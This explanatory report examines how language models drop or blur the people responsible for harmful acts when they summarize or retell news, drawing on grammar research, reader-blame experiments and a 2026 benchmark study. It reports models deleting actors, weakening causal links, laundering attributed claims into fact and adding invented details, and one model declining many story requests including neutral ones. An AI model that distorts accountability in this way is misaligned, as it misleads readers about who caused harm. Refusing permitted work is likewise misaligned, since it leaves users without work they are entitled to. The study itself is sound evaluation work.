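# Loss of named perpetrators and decision-makers when language models summarize or rewrite texts

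## What does it mean for a text to lose the person responsible?

People use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to shorten reports, reword paragraphs and make difficult emails more polite. In doing so, a model can keep an event but drop whoever caused it, so that an article in which a named officer shot a man becomes a summary in which a shooting took place. This section is about the loss of the responsible actor, the person or body that, according to the source text, did a harmful act or made a decision. Few studies have measured this loss directly, and those are recent, but the vocabulary for describing it is older and comes largely from linguistics and the study of news language.

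Here is an invented example:

> On the night of 3 March the plant manager, Helen Marsh, ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running although its pressure alarm had sounded. Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel, had twice refused the budget to repair the relief valve. The valve failed, the furnace burst and the blast killed two workers.

Suppose an editor or a model rewrites this one step at a time. The mildest change replaces the names with job titles:

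> The plant manager ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running despite an alarm, after the operations director had twice refused the repair budget. The blast killed two workers.

Colleagues at the plant still know who these people are. An outsider does not, and cannot look for either name in earlier accident reports or ask either person for an explanation. If the manager's job has changed hands since March, readers may blame the successor. The next version puts the company in place of both people:

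> Tarn Steel kept Furnace 2 running despite an alarm after twice refusing to pay for repairs. The blast killed two workers.

Two decisions, by two people at different levels, have merged into the conduct of one firm. A reader can no longer find out whether the order came from the plant or from head office, or that the person who overrode the alarm was not the person who controlled the money. Then the company goes as well:

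> Furnace 2 was kept running despite an alarm after repairs had twice been refused. Two workers were killed.

For all the reader knows, an insurer or a contractor refused the repairs. The grammar still implies that somebody did, which at least leaves a question to ask. Turning the actions into nouns weakens even that:

> The continued operation of Furnace 2 after an alarm, following two refusals of a repair budget, ended in two deaths.

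"Continued operation" fits an order, a habit or plain inattention, so the reader cannot tell whether anyone decided anything that night. The dead have also stopped being workers and might have been visitors. Last comes a bare condition:

> A fatal incident occurred at the plant.

The text no longer mentions the alarm, the order or the refusals, so a reader has no reason to suspect that a decision came before the deaths.

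### The grammar of agency

In grammar, the agent is the participant who performs the action a clause describes. The agent is often the subject, but not always. Lund is the agent in both "Lund refused the budget" and "the budget was refused by Lund", but he is the subject only in the first.

Pullum (2010), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, calls a passive with a "by" phrase a long passive. Without the phrase ("the budget was refused"), it is a short or agentless passive, which implies that some person or circumstance was responsible but doesn't identify which. Short passives are much more common. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, ran a parser over 2,000 news articles and found that 13.5 percent of predicates were passive and 11.6 percent were passive with no agent, so about six passives in seven left out the actor. Academic prose shows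 a similar pattern. In 366 titles and abstracts on generative AI in higher education, Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, found that responsibility fell largely on educators, institutions and policy, or else was obscured by passives and actions turned into nouns.

Such omissions explain the passive's bad reputation, but the fault lies in leaving out the "by" phrase, not in the passive itself. A long passive, which keeps that phrase, can even emphasize the actor. Pullum points out that the "by" phrase must carry information at least as new as the subject, which makes it a natural place to reveal who acted, as in "The repair budget was refused, twice, by Peter Lund."

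A nominalization expresses an action as a noun, such as "refusal", "operation" or "the destruction of the village". In English, a writer can name the actor ("Lund's refusal") but doesn't have to. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2022), a study of American television news about police killings, discusses the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which mentions an officer but leaves unclear whether the officer fired and whether anyone died.

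Intransitive verbs take no object and need no agent, so "the valve failed", "the furnace burst" and "two workers died" are all complete sentences. In the furnace passage, the first two are also true and useful, since a reader needs to know what physically went wrong. They mislead only when nothing else remains of the passage. In *The representation of social actors*, van Leeuwen gives an example from a text about schooling, in which a playhouse door "opened" and the teacher looked in. The teacher presumably opened it, but the wind might have, and the wording makes her intrusion seem like a natural event. A single word can have a similar effect. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) cites reports of femicide, where "dead" in place of "murdered" can obscure the killer's agency.

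A writer may also name an institution, a place or an object in place of a person. Van Leeuwen's examples include "Australia was bringing in about 70,000 migrants a year" and a report in which a mortar shell slams into Sarajevo's marketplace, with no mention of who fired it. In the furnace example, a writer might put "head office refused the repairs" or "a faulty valve killed two workers". Such wording can be accurate. If the board of Tarn Steel had voted the repairs down, the company would be the right actor to name, and naming one director would distort what happened.

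Moreno-Medina and colleagues rank the main constructions from clearest to least clear: active, passive with an agent, nominalization, passive without an agent, and intransitive. They place nominalization above the agentless passive because their example, "officer-involved", still mentions the police. The order is reversed in the furnace example because "continued operation" leaves out Marsh entirely. A sentence's clarity therefore depends on its wording as well as its construction.

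Sentences in the active voice can also lose the person responsible. Park and colleagues had a language model retell an article from Cagliari about a man arrested on suspicion of raping his former partner. In the article the man "allegedly raped her". In the retelling the two of them talk about their past relationship, and then the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Every clause in the retelling is active, but the subject of the clause about the assault is now the conversation instead of the man. Pullum collected many active sentences that critics had condemned as evasive passives, among them "a struggle ensued" and "bombs land". The critics were sometimes right that a sentence was evasive, but wrong to call it passive. Researchers who count passives in a model's output will therefore miss sentences like these and wrongly flag the one that ends in "by Peter Lund", which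 names the person responsible.

### Four kinds of loss

In actor deletion, the output keeps the act but omits who did it, as in "repairs had twice been refused". Van Leeuwen calls this suppression. It leaves a trace, because a reader can still ask who refused the repairs. Park and colleagues call much the same thing a Vanishing Actor and give the example of "The army burned the village" becoming "the village burned".

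Actor demotion is milder because the output still points to the actor, but less precisely or less prominently, through a job title, a company name or a subordinate clause near the end. The output can also name the actor and describe the act separately, leaving the reader to connect them, as in "Helen Marsh manages the plant. On 3 March Furnace 2 was kept running despite an alarm." Van Leeuwen calls this backgrounding and observes that readers can infer the actor with reasonable but never total certainty. A computer search for "Helen Marsh" would miss this kind of demotion because the name is still in the text.

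In event omission, the text leaves out both the act and the person who did it. Van Leeuwen calls this radical exclusion and notes that it leaves no trace in the text, so readers can detect it only by comparing the text with another account of the same events. Someone who reads only "the valve failed and the blast killed two workers" cannot know that there was a budget request.

The remaining kind is assigning responsibility to the wrong party, as in "Peter Lund ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running". Park and colleagues use the category Role Reversal for cases where the perpetrator and victim are swapped or blurred. Misassignment is broader, because blame can also shift to a colleague, a subordinate or a piece of equipment.

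All four presuppose a source that identifies someone. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit part of its definition of erasure, a broader idea that covers language technology playing down people, groups and histories. A summary should reflect its input document, so it can't reasonably be faulted for omitting what the document never contained. The paper's worked example is a news summary ending "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", compared with a possible alternative, "police officers shot and killed him". If the article contained only the vaguer wording, a model that repeats it has lost nothing. Erasure in this sense also requires a judgment that the output reproduces an undesirable social pattern, such as minimizing police violence. Actor loss requires only a comparison with the source, so one can count it before deciding whether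 a given omission was justified.

Source attribution, which identifies who made a claim, as in "police said", is also separate from naming the actor. A text can keep the source and still omit the actor. One broadcast in the data of Moreno-Medina and colleagues cited officials for the news that a man of 45 "was shot after he refused to drop a knife". The viewer learns who made the claim but not who fired, and the victim is the only person in the story described as doing anything.

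### Why decision-makers are easier to lose

Verbs such as "kill" and "shoot" express the actor, the act and the harm together. Moreno-Medina and colleagues draw on psycholinguistic research holding that these verbs imply direct and intentional causation, with no other actor in between. The plainest report of a fatal police shooting therefore has the officer as its subject, and a writer who wants to leave the officer out has to rearrange the sentence.

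The sentence "Peter Lund killed two workers" would claim far more than the facts support. Lund refused to provide some money, which led to a worn valve, then a burst furnace and the two deaths. Marsh's order came between the refusal and the deaths. To include Lund, a text has to describe his refusal in a separate clause. In a news report, that clause is usually background, written in the past perfect ("had twice refused") because the refusal happened before the main events. The story still seems complete without it, and any summarizer that favours the central event over its background will tend to cut it.

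Marsh was closer to the harm, but she too acted through other people. Pullum's sentence "The government had the case investigated by the police" includes both the party that decided and the party that carried out the decision. Shortening it to "the police investigated the case" removes the government, although the sentence is still active and true. Shortening the furnace passage in the same way gives "the crew kept Furnace 2 running despite an alarm", which is also true but leaves the responsibility with the people who took the order.

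Decision-makers who are distant from the harm are also vulnerable in another way, because their decisions matter to the story only through their link to the outcome. Park and colleagues call it Causal Fading when a retelling keeps two events but loosens the connection between them, as when "died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths". In "Peter Lund twice refused a repair budget. In March a furnace blast killed two workers", Lund's name and act are both intact, but the text doesn't link his refusals to the blast, so a reader may wonder why he is mentioned.

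This is an inference from English grammar and the habits of news writing, with an exception when the decision is itself the news. An article about a minister who ordered an airstrike will probably name the minister in its headline and the pilots nowhere, so in that case the direct perpetrators are the ones at risk of being lost.

### What each kind of rewriting permits

How serious a loss is depends partly on what the user asked for. A summary may omit facts, since it has to be shorter than its source, but it may not add or alter them. Its compression ratio is its length divided by the length of the source. The summaries that Park and colleagues requested had a ratio of 0.55, which leaves room for a good deal of detail. At 0.05, a summarizer could hardly avoid dropping acts.

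A paraphrase may change the words and sentence structure but must keep the content. The paraphrase instructions in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) specify "same meaning, different wording" and require the model to preserve names, numbers, dates and locations exactly. Deleting Marsh would break that rule, but moving her to a less prominent place in the sentence might not. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) includes changes of subordination among its types of paraphrase, such as moving material from a main clause into a relative clause. "Furnace 2, which Helen Marsh had ordered the crew to keep running, burst on 3 March" would qualify, even though it reduces her order to an aside.

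Polishing is supposed to improve fluency, grammar or style without changing the meaning. The prompts in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) let an experimenter set how much the model may edit, down to the number of words, but always require it to preserve the meaning. Ordinary requests are looser. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used prompts meant to resemble them. One asks for a more formal text "without adding or removing content", while another is just "Rephrase the following text", which leaves the model to decide what counts as the same text. A request to make a passage "more concise while preserving meaning" falls between polishing and summarizing, and a model could take it as permission to drop Lund's clause.

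Tone-softening means rewriting a text to sound more polite, neutral or professional while supposedly keeping its content. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, has a category for requests like this, which change a text's register, tone or length but preserve its meaning. Softening has a difficulty that the other tasks lack, because much of a text's harshness can come from its content. "Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running although its pressure alarm had sounded" is harsh largely because it says that an identifiable person overrode a warning. Changing adjectives would not remove that accusation. The easy way to make the sentence gentler is to remove the accused, as human editors know. Pullum quotes a BBC blog post on the sensitive reporting of school shootings, which recommends "Five girls have died" over a sentence in which a man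 goes in and shoots them. (The post wrongly calls the gentler sentence passive.) The BBC writer had a considered reason for leaving the gunman out, but a model asked to make an accident report "more professional" may do the same thing without anyone having weighed the choice.

A rewrite can also be intended to change how responsible a perpetrator appears. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) had models reword descriptions of gender-based violence for this purpose. In the four ordinary tasks, any such change is a side effect.

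### Faithfulness and actor recall

Researchers who evaluate summaries usually begin with faithfulness, the agreement of a summary with its source. Under the evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a source document D supports a summary sentence s when D ⊨ s, meaning that s must be true if D is.

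Entailment in this sense allows information to be lost. If Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep the furnace running and they obeyed, it follows that the plant manager did so, that the furnace was kept running, and that it ran. "A fatal incident occurred at the plant" also follows from the furnace passage, so a strict faithfulness checker would have no reason to object to it. Some guidelines explicitly permit such losses. Under the annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence remains factually consistent if it omits some or all of the specific details, or if it uses broader terms for specific ones. The first rule permits actor deletion and the second permits demotion. Of the four kinds of loss, only assignment to the wrong party is a faithfulness error by definition.

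The missing half of the assessment is often called coverage. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) scores the two halves separately from 0 to 5, and its coverage rubric lists "primary actors" among the things a summary should include. *LOOMSUM* (2026) uses the term "grounded omission" for output that the source supports but that leaves out the important claims. A general coverage score combines actors with outcomes, figures and other content, so a summary could score well while omitting the people responsible.

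Actor recall is a narrower measure. It is the share of acts with a stated actor in the source that appear in the output with that actor still identified. A longer inquiry report on the furnace, also fictional, might contain five such acts. Marsh ordered the furnace kept running. Lund refused the repair budget in June and again in November. A supervisor named Cole silenced the alarm, and an inspector named Webb passed the valve without testing it. A summary reads: "Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep the furnace running. Peter Lund had refused a repair budget in November, and the valve had passed inspection untested."

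The summary keeps three of the five acts, so event retention is 3/5. It identifies the actor for two of those three, so actor retention among the kept acts is 2/3. Actor recall is the product:

3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5

If a source states the actor for N acts, and the output keeps K of those acts and identifies the actor in A of the K, then A/N = K/N × A/K, provided K is not zero.

The two factors are worth reporting separately because the same recall can have different causes. A summary that kept all five acts but named the actor in only two would also score 2/5, entirely through deletion. A summary that kept only two acts and named the actor in both would score 2/5 entirely through event omission, which a tight length limit might excuse. A paraphrase or polish should keep every act (K = N), so any omitted act is already an error.

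Actor recall depends on what counts as "identified". If the summary had read "the operations director had refused a repair budget", a strict count that requires names would fall to 1/5, while a lenient count that accepts a recognizable job title would stay at 2/5. The difference between the two counts roughly measures demotion. Misassignment needs a separate count, because a summary that attributed Webb's inspection to Cole would be worse than one that attributed it to nobody, yet both would have the same recall. Actor recall also misses faded causes, since an output that attached the right name to all five acts but connected none of them to the blast would score 5/5.

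## Do readers judge differently when the responsible party goes unnamed?

Readers do judge differently, though usually by a modest amount. In the largest experiment on the question, Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that Americans who read about a police killing were nine percentage points less likely to hold the officer morally responsible when the story did not say outright that an officer had killed the man. Moving the officer into a "by" phrase made no clear difference. People wrote the stories used in this and similar experiments, so applying the results to text written by language models takes some inference.

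### How American television reports police killings

The experiment grew out of a study of news language. Moreno-Medina and colleagues searched the closed captions of news broadcasts on 948 American television stations from 2013 to 2019 for stories about gun killings by police officers and by civilians. Their final sample has 466,636 sentences, linked to 5,759 police killings and 7,943 civilian homicides.

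After a police killing, reporters usually know at least that an officer fired, but on the first night after a civilian homicide they often don't know who did it, so writing "a man was shot" is honest. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only civilian homicides for which the story named a suspect. Software then identified who did what to whom in each sentence and flagged four structures that can obscure responsibility: passives, passives with no agent, nominalizations and intransitive verbs.

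At least one of the four appeared in 36 percent of sentences about police killings and 29 percent of sentences about civilian ones. After adjustment for the victim's age, sex and race and for the station, the gap was 7.4 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter. In the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to notice, the gap was 12 points, an increase of about 40 percent.

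These figures overstate how often the officer goes unmentioned, because they include passives that mention the officer, such as "was killed by a police officer". Subtracting the study's agentless passives from all its passives shows that about 3.6 points of the 5.1-point gap in passives come from sentences that do mention the officer. Sentences with no explicit agent were only 3.4 points more common for police killings than for civilian ones overall, and 7.1 points more common among first sentences. In a smaller sample from 166 newspapers, the first-sentence gap was again about 7 points, although nominalizations were more common for civilian killings.

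Some of this wording probably comes from the police. The researchers could compare television coverage with the department's report for 60 killings, and the coverage was more obscure when the report was. Canadian reporters also rely heavily on officials. Samir, Dhillon and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,000 articles on deaths involving police in *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting*, and found officials' views nearly three times as often as those of relatives, witnesses and other civilians.

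### What readers concluded

For the experiment, Moreno-Medina and colleagues recruited 2,402 American adults online in March 2022. Everyone read a headline and four sentences about the same real but anonymized case, in which an officer answered a domestic violence call and killed a 52-year-old man. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four wordings, and half the stories added that the man "was reportedly armed". Participants said whether the officer was morally responsible for the death and rated their support for departmental and legal penalties from 1 to 7. They also retold the story in their own words, and assistants coded half of the retellings.

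The first row below gives the results for the active wording, and the other rows give the change from it.

| Headline | Officer morally responsible | Department penalty | Legal penalty | Retelling says an officer shot or killed the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 72% | 3.93 | 3.73 | 92% |
| "was killed by a police officer" | −2 points | 0.00 | +0.03 | −1 point |
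| "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | −6 points | −0.28 | −0.31 | −2 points |
| "died in an officer-involved shooting" | −11 points | −0.27 | −0.26 | −16 points |

Taken together, the two "officer-involved" versions lowered the share of readers who held the officer responsible by 9 points and support for penalties by 7 to 8 percent. The penalty effects are small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The long passive had no statistically significant effects, but the margin of error on responsibility is about plus or minus six points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

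The retellings suggest that some readers blame the officer less because they don't realize who fired, while others realize it and care less. People who read "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" were almost as likely as anyone else to report that an officer had shot or killed the man, yet fewer of them held the officer responsible. Those who read "died" more often missed that fact. The retellings may understate how many missed it because, according to the article, they came at the end of the survey, after participants had rated the statement that the officer was "justified in shooting the person", which could have told them who fired.

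Readers also tended to copy the story's grammar when they retold it. Among people who had read the active version, 7 percent described the killing without an agent. The share was 12 points higher among those who had read "killed in an officer-involved shooting" and 22 points higher among those who had read "died", so a vague text can also affect people who only hear the story secondhand.

Effects beyond the case itself were weaker. When participants divided a possible $100 donation between police reform and officers' well-being, those who had read an "officer-involved" version gave reform about 4 percent less, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. In a national survey, people whose local stations had just used more obscuring language scored 0.034 of a point higher on a five-point scale of support for police funding. The article's text gives this effect as 9.5 percent for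 every ten-point rise in such language, which its table doesn't support. The researchers also could not tell whether those people had watched the news.

### Why the victim's weapon mattered

The wording made more difference when the story did not mention a weapon. Of those who read the active version, 80 percent held the officer responsible, and leaving out the explicit agent lowered that figure by 12 points. When the man "was reportedly armed", the figure was 66 percent and fell by 7 points. Support for penalties also fell, by 0.40 of a point without a weapon and by about 0.25 with one.

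Moreno-Medina and colleagues explain this by treating a weapon and vague wording as substitutes. If the dead man was armed, some readers will consider the shooting justified however the story is worded, so the wording sways fewer people than when he was unarmed. Mentioning a weapon lowered perceived responsibility by 9 points, as much as removing the agent did, and lowered support for penalties by nearly three times as much as the wording did.

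The explanation is plausible, and all 15 comparisons in the paper are in the direction it predicts. But the comparisons overlap heavily, and the differences between the armed and unarmed versions were not statistically significant. The experiment is much better evidence that wording matters than that it matters more for unarmed victims. The news data do show a clear difference between armed and unarmed victims. Compared with civilian homicides, obscuring language was 13 points more common when police killed someone with no reported weapon, and about 6 points more common when the victim reportedly had one.

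### Accidents and sexual violence

Readers' judgments can shift even when the person's name stays in the text. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs. Smith and a restaurant fire. In one version, she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited, although she was still the person reaching across the table. Students rated her blame at 4.83 on a seven-point scale after the first version and 4.01 after the second. They wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage after the first and $689 after the second. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, far larger than the effect on penalties in the police experiment.

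One reason may be that "the candle toppled" leaves open whether she knocked it over, so readers may have imagined a different accident. Two further experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. In one, 179 students learned that an independent panel had already rated Mrs. Smith's blame as low, middling or high, and the wording still changed how much they asked her to pay ($731 against $578). In the other, 589 people judged the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" assigned him 39 percent of the blame, compared with 30 percent for those who read that "part of the bodice tore". Nearly everyone already knew about the incident, and watching the video before or after reading did not remove the effect.

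Concern about the passive in reports of sexual violence is older. Moreno-Medina and colleagues quote a summary of research from 1995 by Nancy Henley, Michelle Miller and Jo Anne Beazley, according to which people accept violence against women more readily after reading "The woman was abused by the man" than after "The man abused the woman". This claim concerns the long passive, which had no clear effect in the police experiment. Both results can be right, since a general attitude to violence differs from a verdict on one officer, but they are weak grounds for assuming that every passive makes every crime seem less serious.

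People's judgments can also affect their wording. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used them tended to assign more financial responsibility. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found that the use of first-person passives varied with the verdict in more than 22,000 accounts that people had posted online for others to judge. Neither result shows that wording affected anyone's judgment, so the experiments with random assignment matter more here.

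Still, if writers choose "it broke" when they think nobody was much at fault, readers may reasonably take the phrase as a hint of that. A model that used the phrase only to save space would then give the same hint by accident.

### Replications

The accident results have held up in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large American sample and found the original effects. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also reported effects on undergraduates' judgments of blame and liability in a conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'*.

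When Tonković and colleagues ran the experiments with Croatian students, the wording affected blame less than it had in English and did not affect the fine. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis from Zagreb, tested descriptions of 13 different accidents on 462 people. The wording affected blame for four of the accidents and punishment for none. FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed, which understates the English result.

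Posavec reviews research showing that Spanish and Japanese speakers are more likely than English speakers to describe an accident without mentioning who caused it. Readers may infer less from such a sentence in a language where it is the usual choice. English effect sizes are a poor guide to how readers respond to a model's summaries in other languages.

### From test stories to AI summaries

None of these experiments compared readers' responses to matching model-written texts with and without the actor. Their results can reasonably be applied to such texts to some extent, since "a man died in an officer-involved shooting" reads the same whether a journalist or a model wrote it. However, it is unclear how closely a model's summary resembles the stories used in the experiments.

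Every version of the police story placed an officer at the scene. Moreno-Medina and colleagues added "officer-involved" because readers of a bare "a person was killed" could not have inferred that the police were there. They then asked whether "the officer" was morally responsible, and that wording also told readers who had acted. Someone who reads only a one-line summary, such as "A man was killed on Friday night", can't judge an officer's responsibility without knowing that an officer was involved, and can't look up a name that the summary has dropped. The nine-point effect comes from readers who could mostly work out who had acted, so it probably understates what is lost when readers can't.

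Already knowing the case helps readers only partly. Someone who has followed the furnace accident can supply Helen Marsh's name when a summary leaves it out, but the Super Bowl experiment suggests that they may still blame her a little less after reading that "the furnace was kept running".

Summaries also leave out other facts, some of which favour the accused. A summary of the police story might drop both the officer and the weapon. Judging by the experiment, omitting the officer would make readers more lenient and omitting the weapon would make them harsher, so the net effect could be in either direction. To find out, researchers would have to show readers whole summaries instead of single sentences.

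The largest gap in the evidence concerns decision-makers. The officer, Mrs. Smith and Timberlake all acted directly, whereas Peter Lund refused a budget months before anyone died. The nearest test is *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), in which 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose advice had put people in hospital. One version made the chatbot the agent ("Dr. A.I. made an error") and the other presented it as the company's tool. Students rated the company's responsibility at an average of 72 out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second, the reverse of the prediction that blaming the chatbot would shield its maker. The predicted shift did appear in a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. Because the result changes direction with the method of analysis, it is weak evidence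 about how readers judge people like Lund.

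## Do models remove the doer when they retell a news event?

Small commercial models seldom remove the doer when they summarize a news article, but they do it several times as often when they turn the same article into a story. This is the main result of the most direct test so far, which Park and colleagues published in October 2026 with the dataset ReTold-2k. On average, 1.4 percent of the summaries and 8.3 percent of the stories kept a harmful act but lost the person who had done it. The researchers did not count several of the ways a summary can lose a responsible actor, so the low figure for summaries is easy to misread as good news.

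### Two rewrites of the same article

The researchers collected 2,000 news articles from seven world regions, with at least 246 from each. They graded about three quarters by how serious the event was, from disasters and financial fraud, through homicides and airstrikes, to massacres and terrorist attacks. The rest cover neutral subjects such as diplomacy, trade and sport.

GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the rewriting. All three are small and cheap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) promote them for high-volume work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* stresses speed and low cost, so a publisher might well choose one of them to process news in bulk. They are far from the strongest models available, so the results may not carry over to better ones. Epoch AI's benchmark page *Claude Haiku 4.5*, for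 example, ranks that model 109th of 240 and gives it an index score of 143, 30 points below the leader.

Each model summarized nearly all the articles at a compression ratio of 0.55. For the stories, the researchers gave each article to only one model and assigned it one of twelve narrators, rotating both so that every model and every narrator got an equal share. The narrators were a victim, a survivor, a descendant, a bereaved relative, the perpetrator, a witness, a neighbour, a rescuer, a historian, a journalist, an investigator and a neutral observer. The prompt asked for about 200 words in the narrator's voice and emotional tone, in chronological order and without invented facts. It also asked for a style vivid enough to illustrate in four pictures. This requirement came from an earlier project, and nobody produced any pictures.

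The main comparison is between each story and the summary that the same model wrote of the same article, so differences between articles or between models can't explain why stories did worse. The models declined 74 of the story requests. Claude declined 72 of them, about one in nine of its assignments. Refusals were almost as common for neutral subjects as for harmful ones, so they probably didn't distort the comparison much.

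### How the judges graded

The researchers used the same three models as judges and gave each rewrite to the two that had not written it. Each judge received the article, the rewrite, the narrator's role and definitions of six kinds of distortion. For each kind, it reported whether the distortion had occurred and, if so, whether the narrator's point of view justified it. For example, a victim may not know what the police said at a later press conference, so a story in the victim's voice can reasonably leave it out.

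A summary has no narrator, so any distortion in one counted as unwarranted. The judges also had to count any change to who did what to whom, or what caused what, as unwarranted, whatever the narrator's perspective.

The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of unwarranted distortion, averaged over the three judges. The number after ± is the standard deviation between judges.

| Distortion | What happens in the rewrite | Summaries | Stories |
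|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses the doer whom the source made explicit | 1.4 ± 1.3 | 8.3 ± 6.8 |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause and effect become two events that merely occur together or in sequence | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 13.6 |
| Role Reversal | The perpetrator and victim change places or become confused | 0.0 | 1.2 ± 1.3 |
| Selective Omission | Substantive content is missing beyond what the length requires | 43.7 ± 18.1 | 32.9 ± 16.1 |
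| Claim Laundering | A claim that the source attributes to someone appears as plain fact | 44.9 ± 24.5 | 34.0 ± 13.8 |
| Invented Addition | The text contains facts or judgments that the source lacks | 41.7 ± 31.7 | 54.6 ± 26.2 |

Park and colleagues call distortions that change who did what to whom "accountability distortions." Vanishing Actor was about six times as common in stories as in summaries, and Causal Fading seven times. The judges disagreed widely about how common each was, but by every judge's figures, each was at least 3.4 times as common in stories. The increase also appeared at every level of gravity, and even for neutral subjects. This is good evidence that these models drop responsible actors more often in this kind of story than in this kind of summary, though the exact percentages are much less certain.

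The researchers found some support for Causal Fading that does not depend on a model's judgment. They searched the texts using fixed rules and found that the rewrites had lost expressions of causation but had mostly replaced expressions of time with different ones. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a similar change in personal narratives revised by models, from explicit causal reasoning to more abstract reflection. Losing causal expressions matters most for distant decision-makers like Peter Lund.

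Stories seem to do better than summaries on Selective Omission and Claim Laundering only because of how the researchers counted. They excluded about a third of all the distortions that the judges found in stories, reasoning that the narrator's perspective justified them, but could exclude none in summaries. The stories were also much shorter, so they almost certainly left out more of the source.

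Claim Laundering concerns source attribution, and losing that attribution can strengthen an accusation rather than obscure the accused. If "prosecutors say that Lund refused the budget" becomes "Lund refused the budget", the reader gets a firmer accusation than the article made. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same problem when they questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about documents on the legal fight over TikTok. One answer turned a senator's opinion into an undisputed statement about the app's dangers. When a model hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as", it did not specify who held that view.

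### The assault in Cagliari

When retelling the Cagliari rape case, the model changed the article's "allegedly raped her" to a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The new wording is neither false nor ungrammatical, but it omits who allegedly committed the assault.

The clause omits the woman as well as the man, since the noun "assault" can be used without naming a doer or a victim. The verb "escalate" also suggests an exchange between two people that got out of hand, so a reader may picture the assault as the end of a quarrel instead of something one person chose to do to another.

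The story keeps the word "alleged," so it is as legally cautious as the article. A reader can also work out whom the police suspect, because the text has just described two people talking, so the loss is backgrounding rather than deletion.

The model's wording is longer than "he allegedly raped her", so saving space can't explain the change. Liu and colleagues ask whether summarization systems reproduce the intransitive verbs and other constructions that obscure responsibility in news reports, but in this case the article was direct and the model introduced the intransitive verb.

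Checks that count passives would have trouble with this sentence, and so would other automatic checks. A program that looks for contradictions would find none, because both texts report an alleged sexual crime. A judge model might not flag the change from "raped" to "sexual assault" either, since it was instructed to ignore broader synonyms.

### Why the count of passives fell

Agentless passives were a poor measure of missing actors. They made up 11.6 percent of predicates in the articles, 9.6 percent in the summaries and 5.9 percent in the stories, yet the judges found the most missing actors in the stories.

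The likely reason is that most agentless passives in the news leave out people readers don't need to know about, rather than hide a perpetrator. Reporters write "the man was taken into custody" because it rarely matters which officer took him. Storytellers need fewer such sentences because their narrators use the active voice to describe what they do, hear, remember and fear.

A retelling can have a lower share of agentless passives, and so a better score, even though it removes the perpetrator. Suppose an article has 100 predicates, 12 of them agentless passives, mostly about arrests and court dates. A model retells it as a neighbour's story with 40 predicates, two of them agentless passives, so the share falls from 12 percent to 5. If the article's only clause about the violence was "he stabbed her" and the model replaced it with "the evening turned violent", the attacker is missing from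 the story's account of the violence.

The fall in passives is therefore mainly evidence that stories and news reports use different grammar, not that the models made anyone's responsibility clearer.

### Lighter or heavier blame

For each distortion, the judges also reported whom it affected and whether it made them look better or worse. Unwarranted distortions affected the perpetrator in 845 judgments, of which 813 had a clear direction. The distortion played down the perpetrator's responsibility in 548 of those 813 (67.4 percent) and made the perpetrator look worse in the other 265.

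Stories in the perpetrator's own voice, where excuses are to be expected, don't explain the result. Without them, the count is 383 lighter to 193 heavier, or 66.5 percent lighter, which is almost the same.

| Narrator | Judgments affecting the perpetrator | Lighter | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 42 | 35 | 2 |
| Rescuer | 82 | 67 | 14 |
| Perpetrator | 239 | 165 | 72 |
| Journalist | 37 | 21 | 14 |
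| Victim | 124 | 65 | 58 |
| Investigator | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Bereaved relative | 79 | 30 | 44 |

The neutral observer has the highest share of changes that are lenient toward the perpetrator, at 83 percent, but the rescuer is only one point lower, and 42 judgments are too few to show a real difference. The other five narrators fall between the rescuer and the journalist. Only the bereaved relative made clearly more harsh changes than lenient ones.

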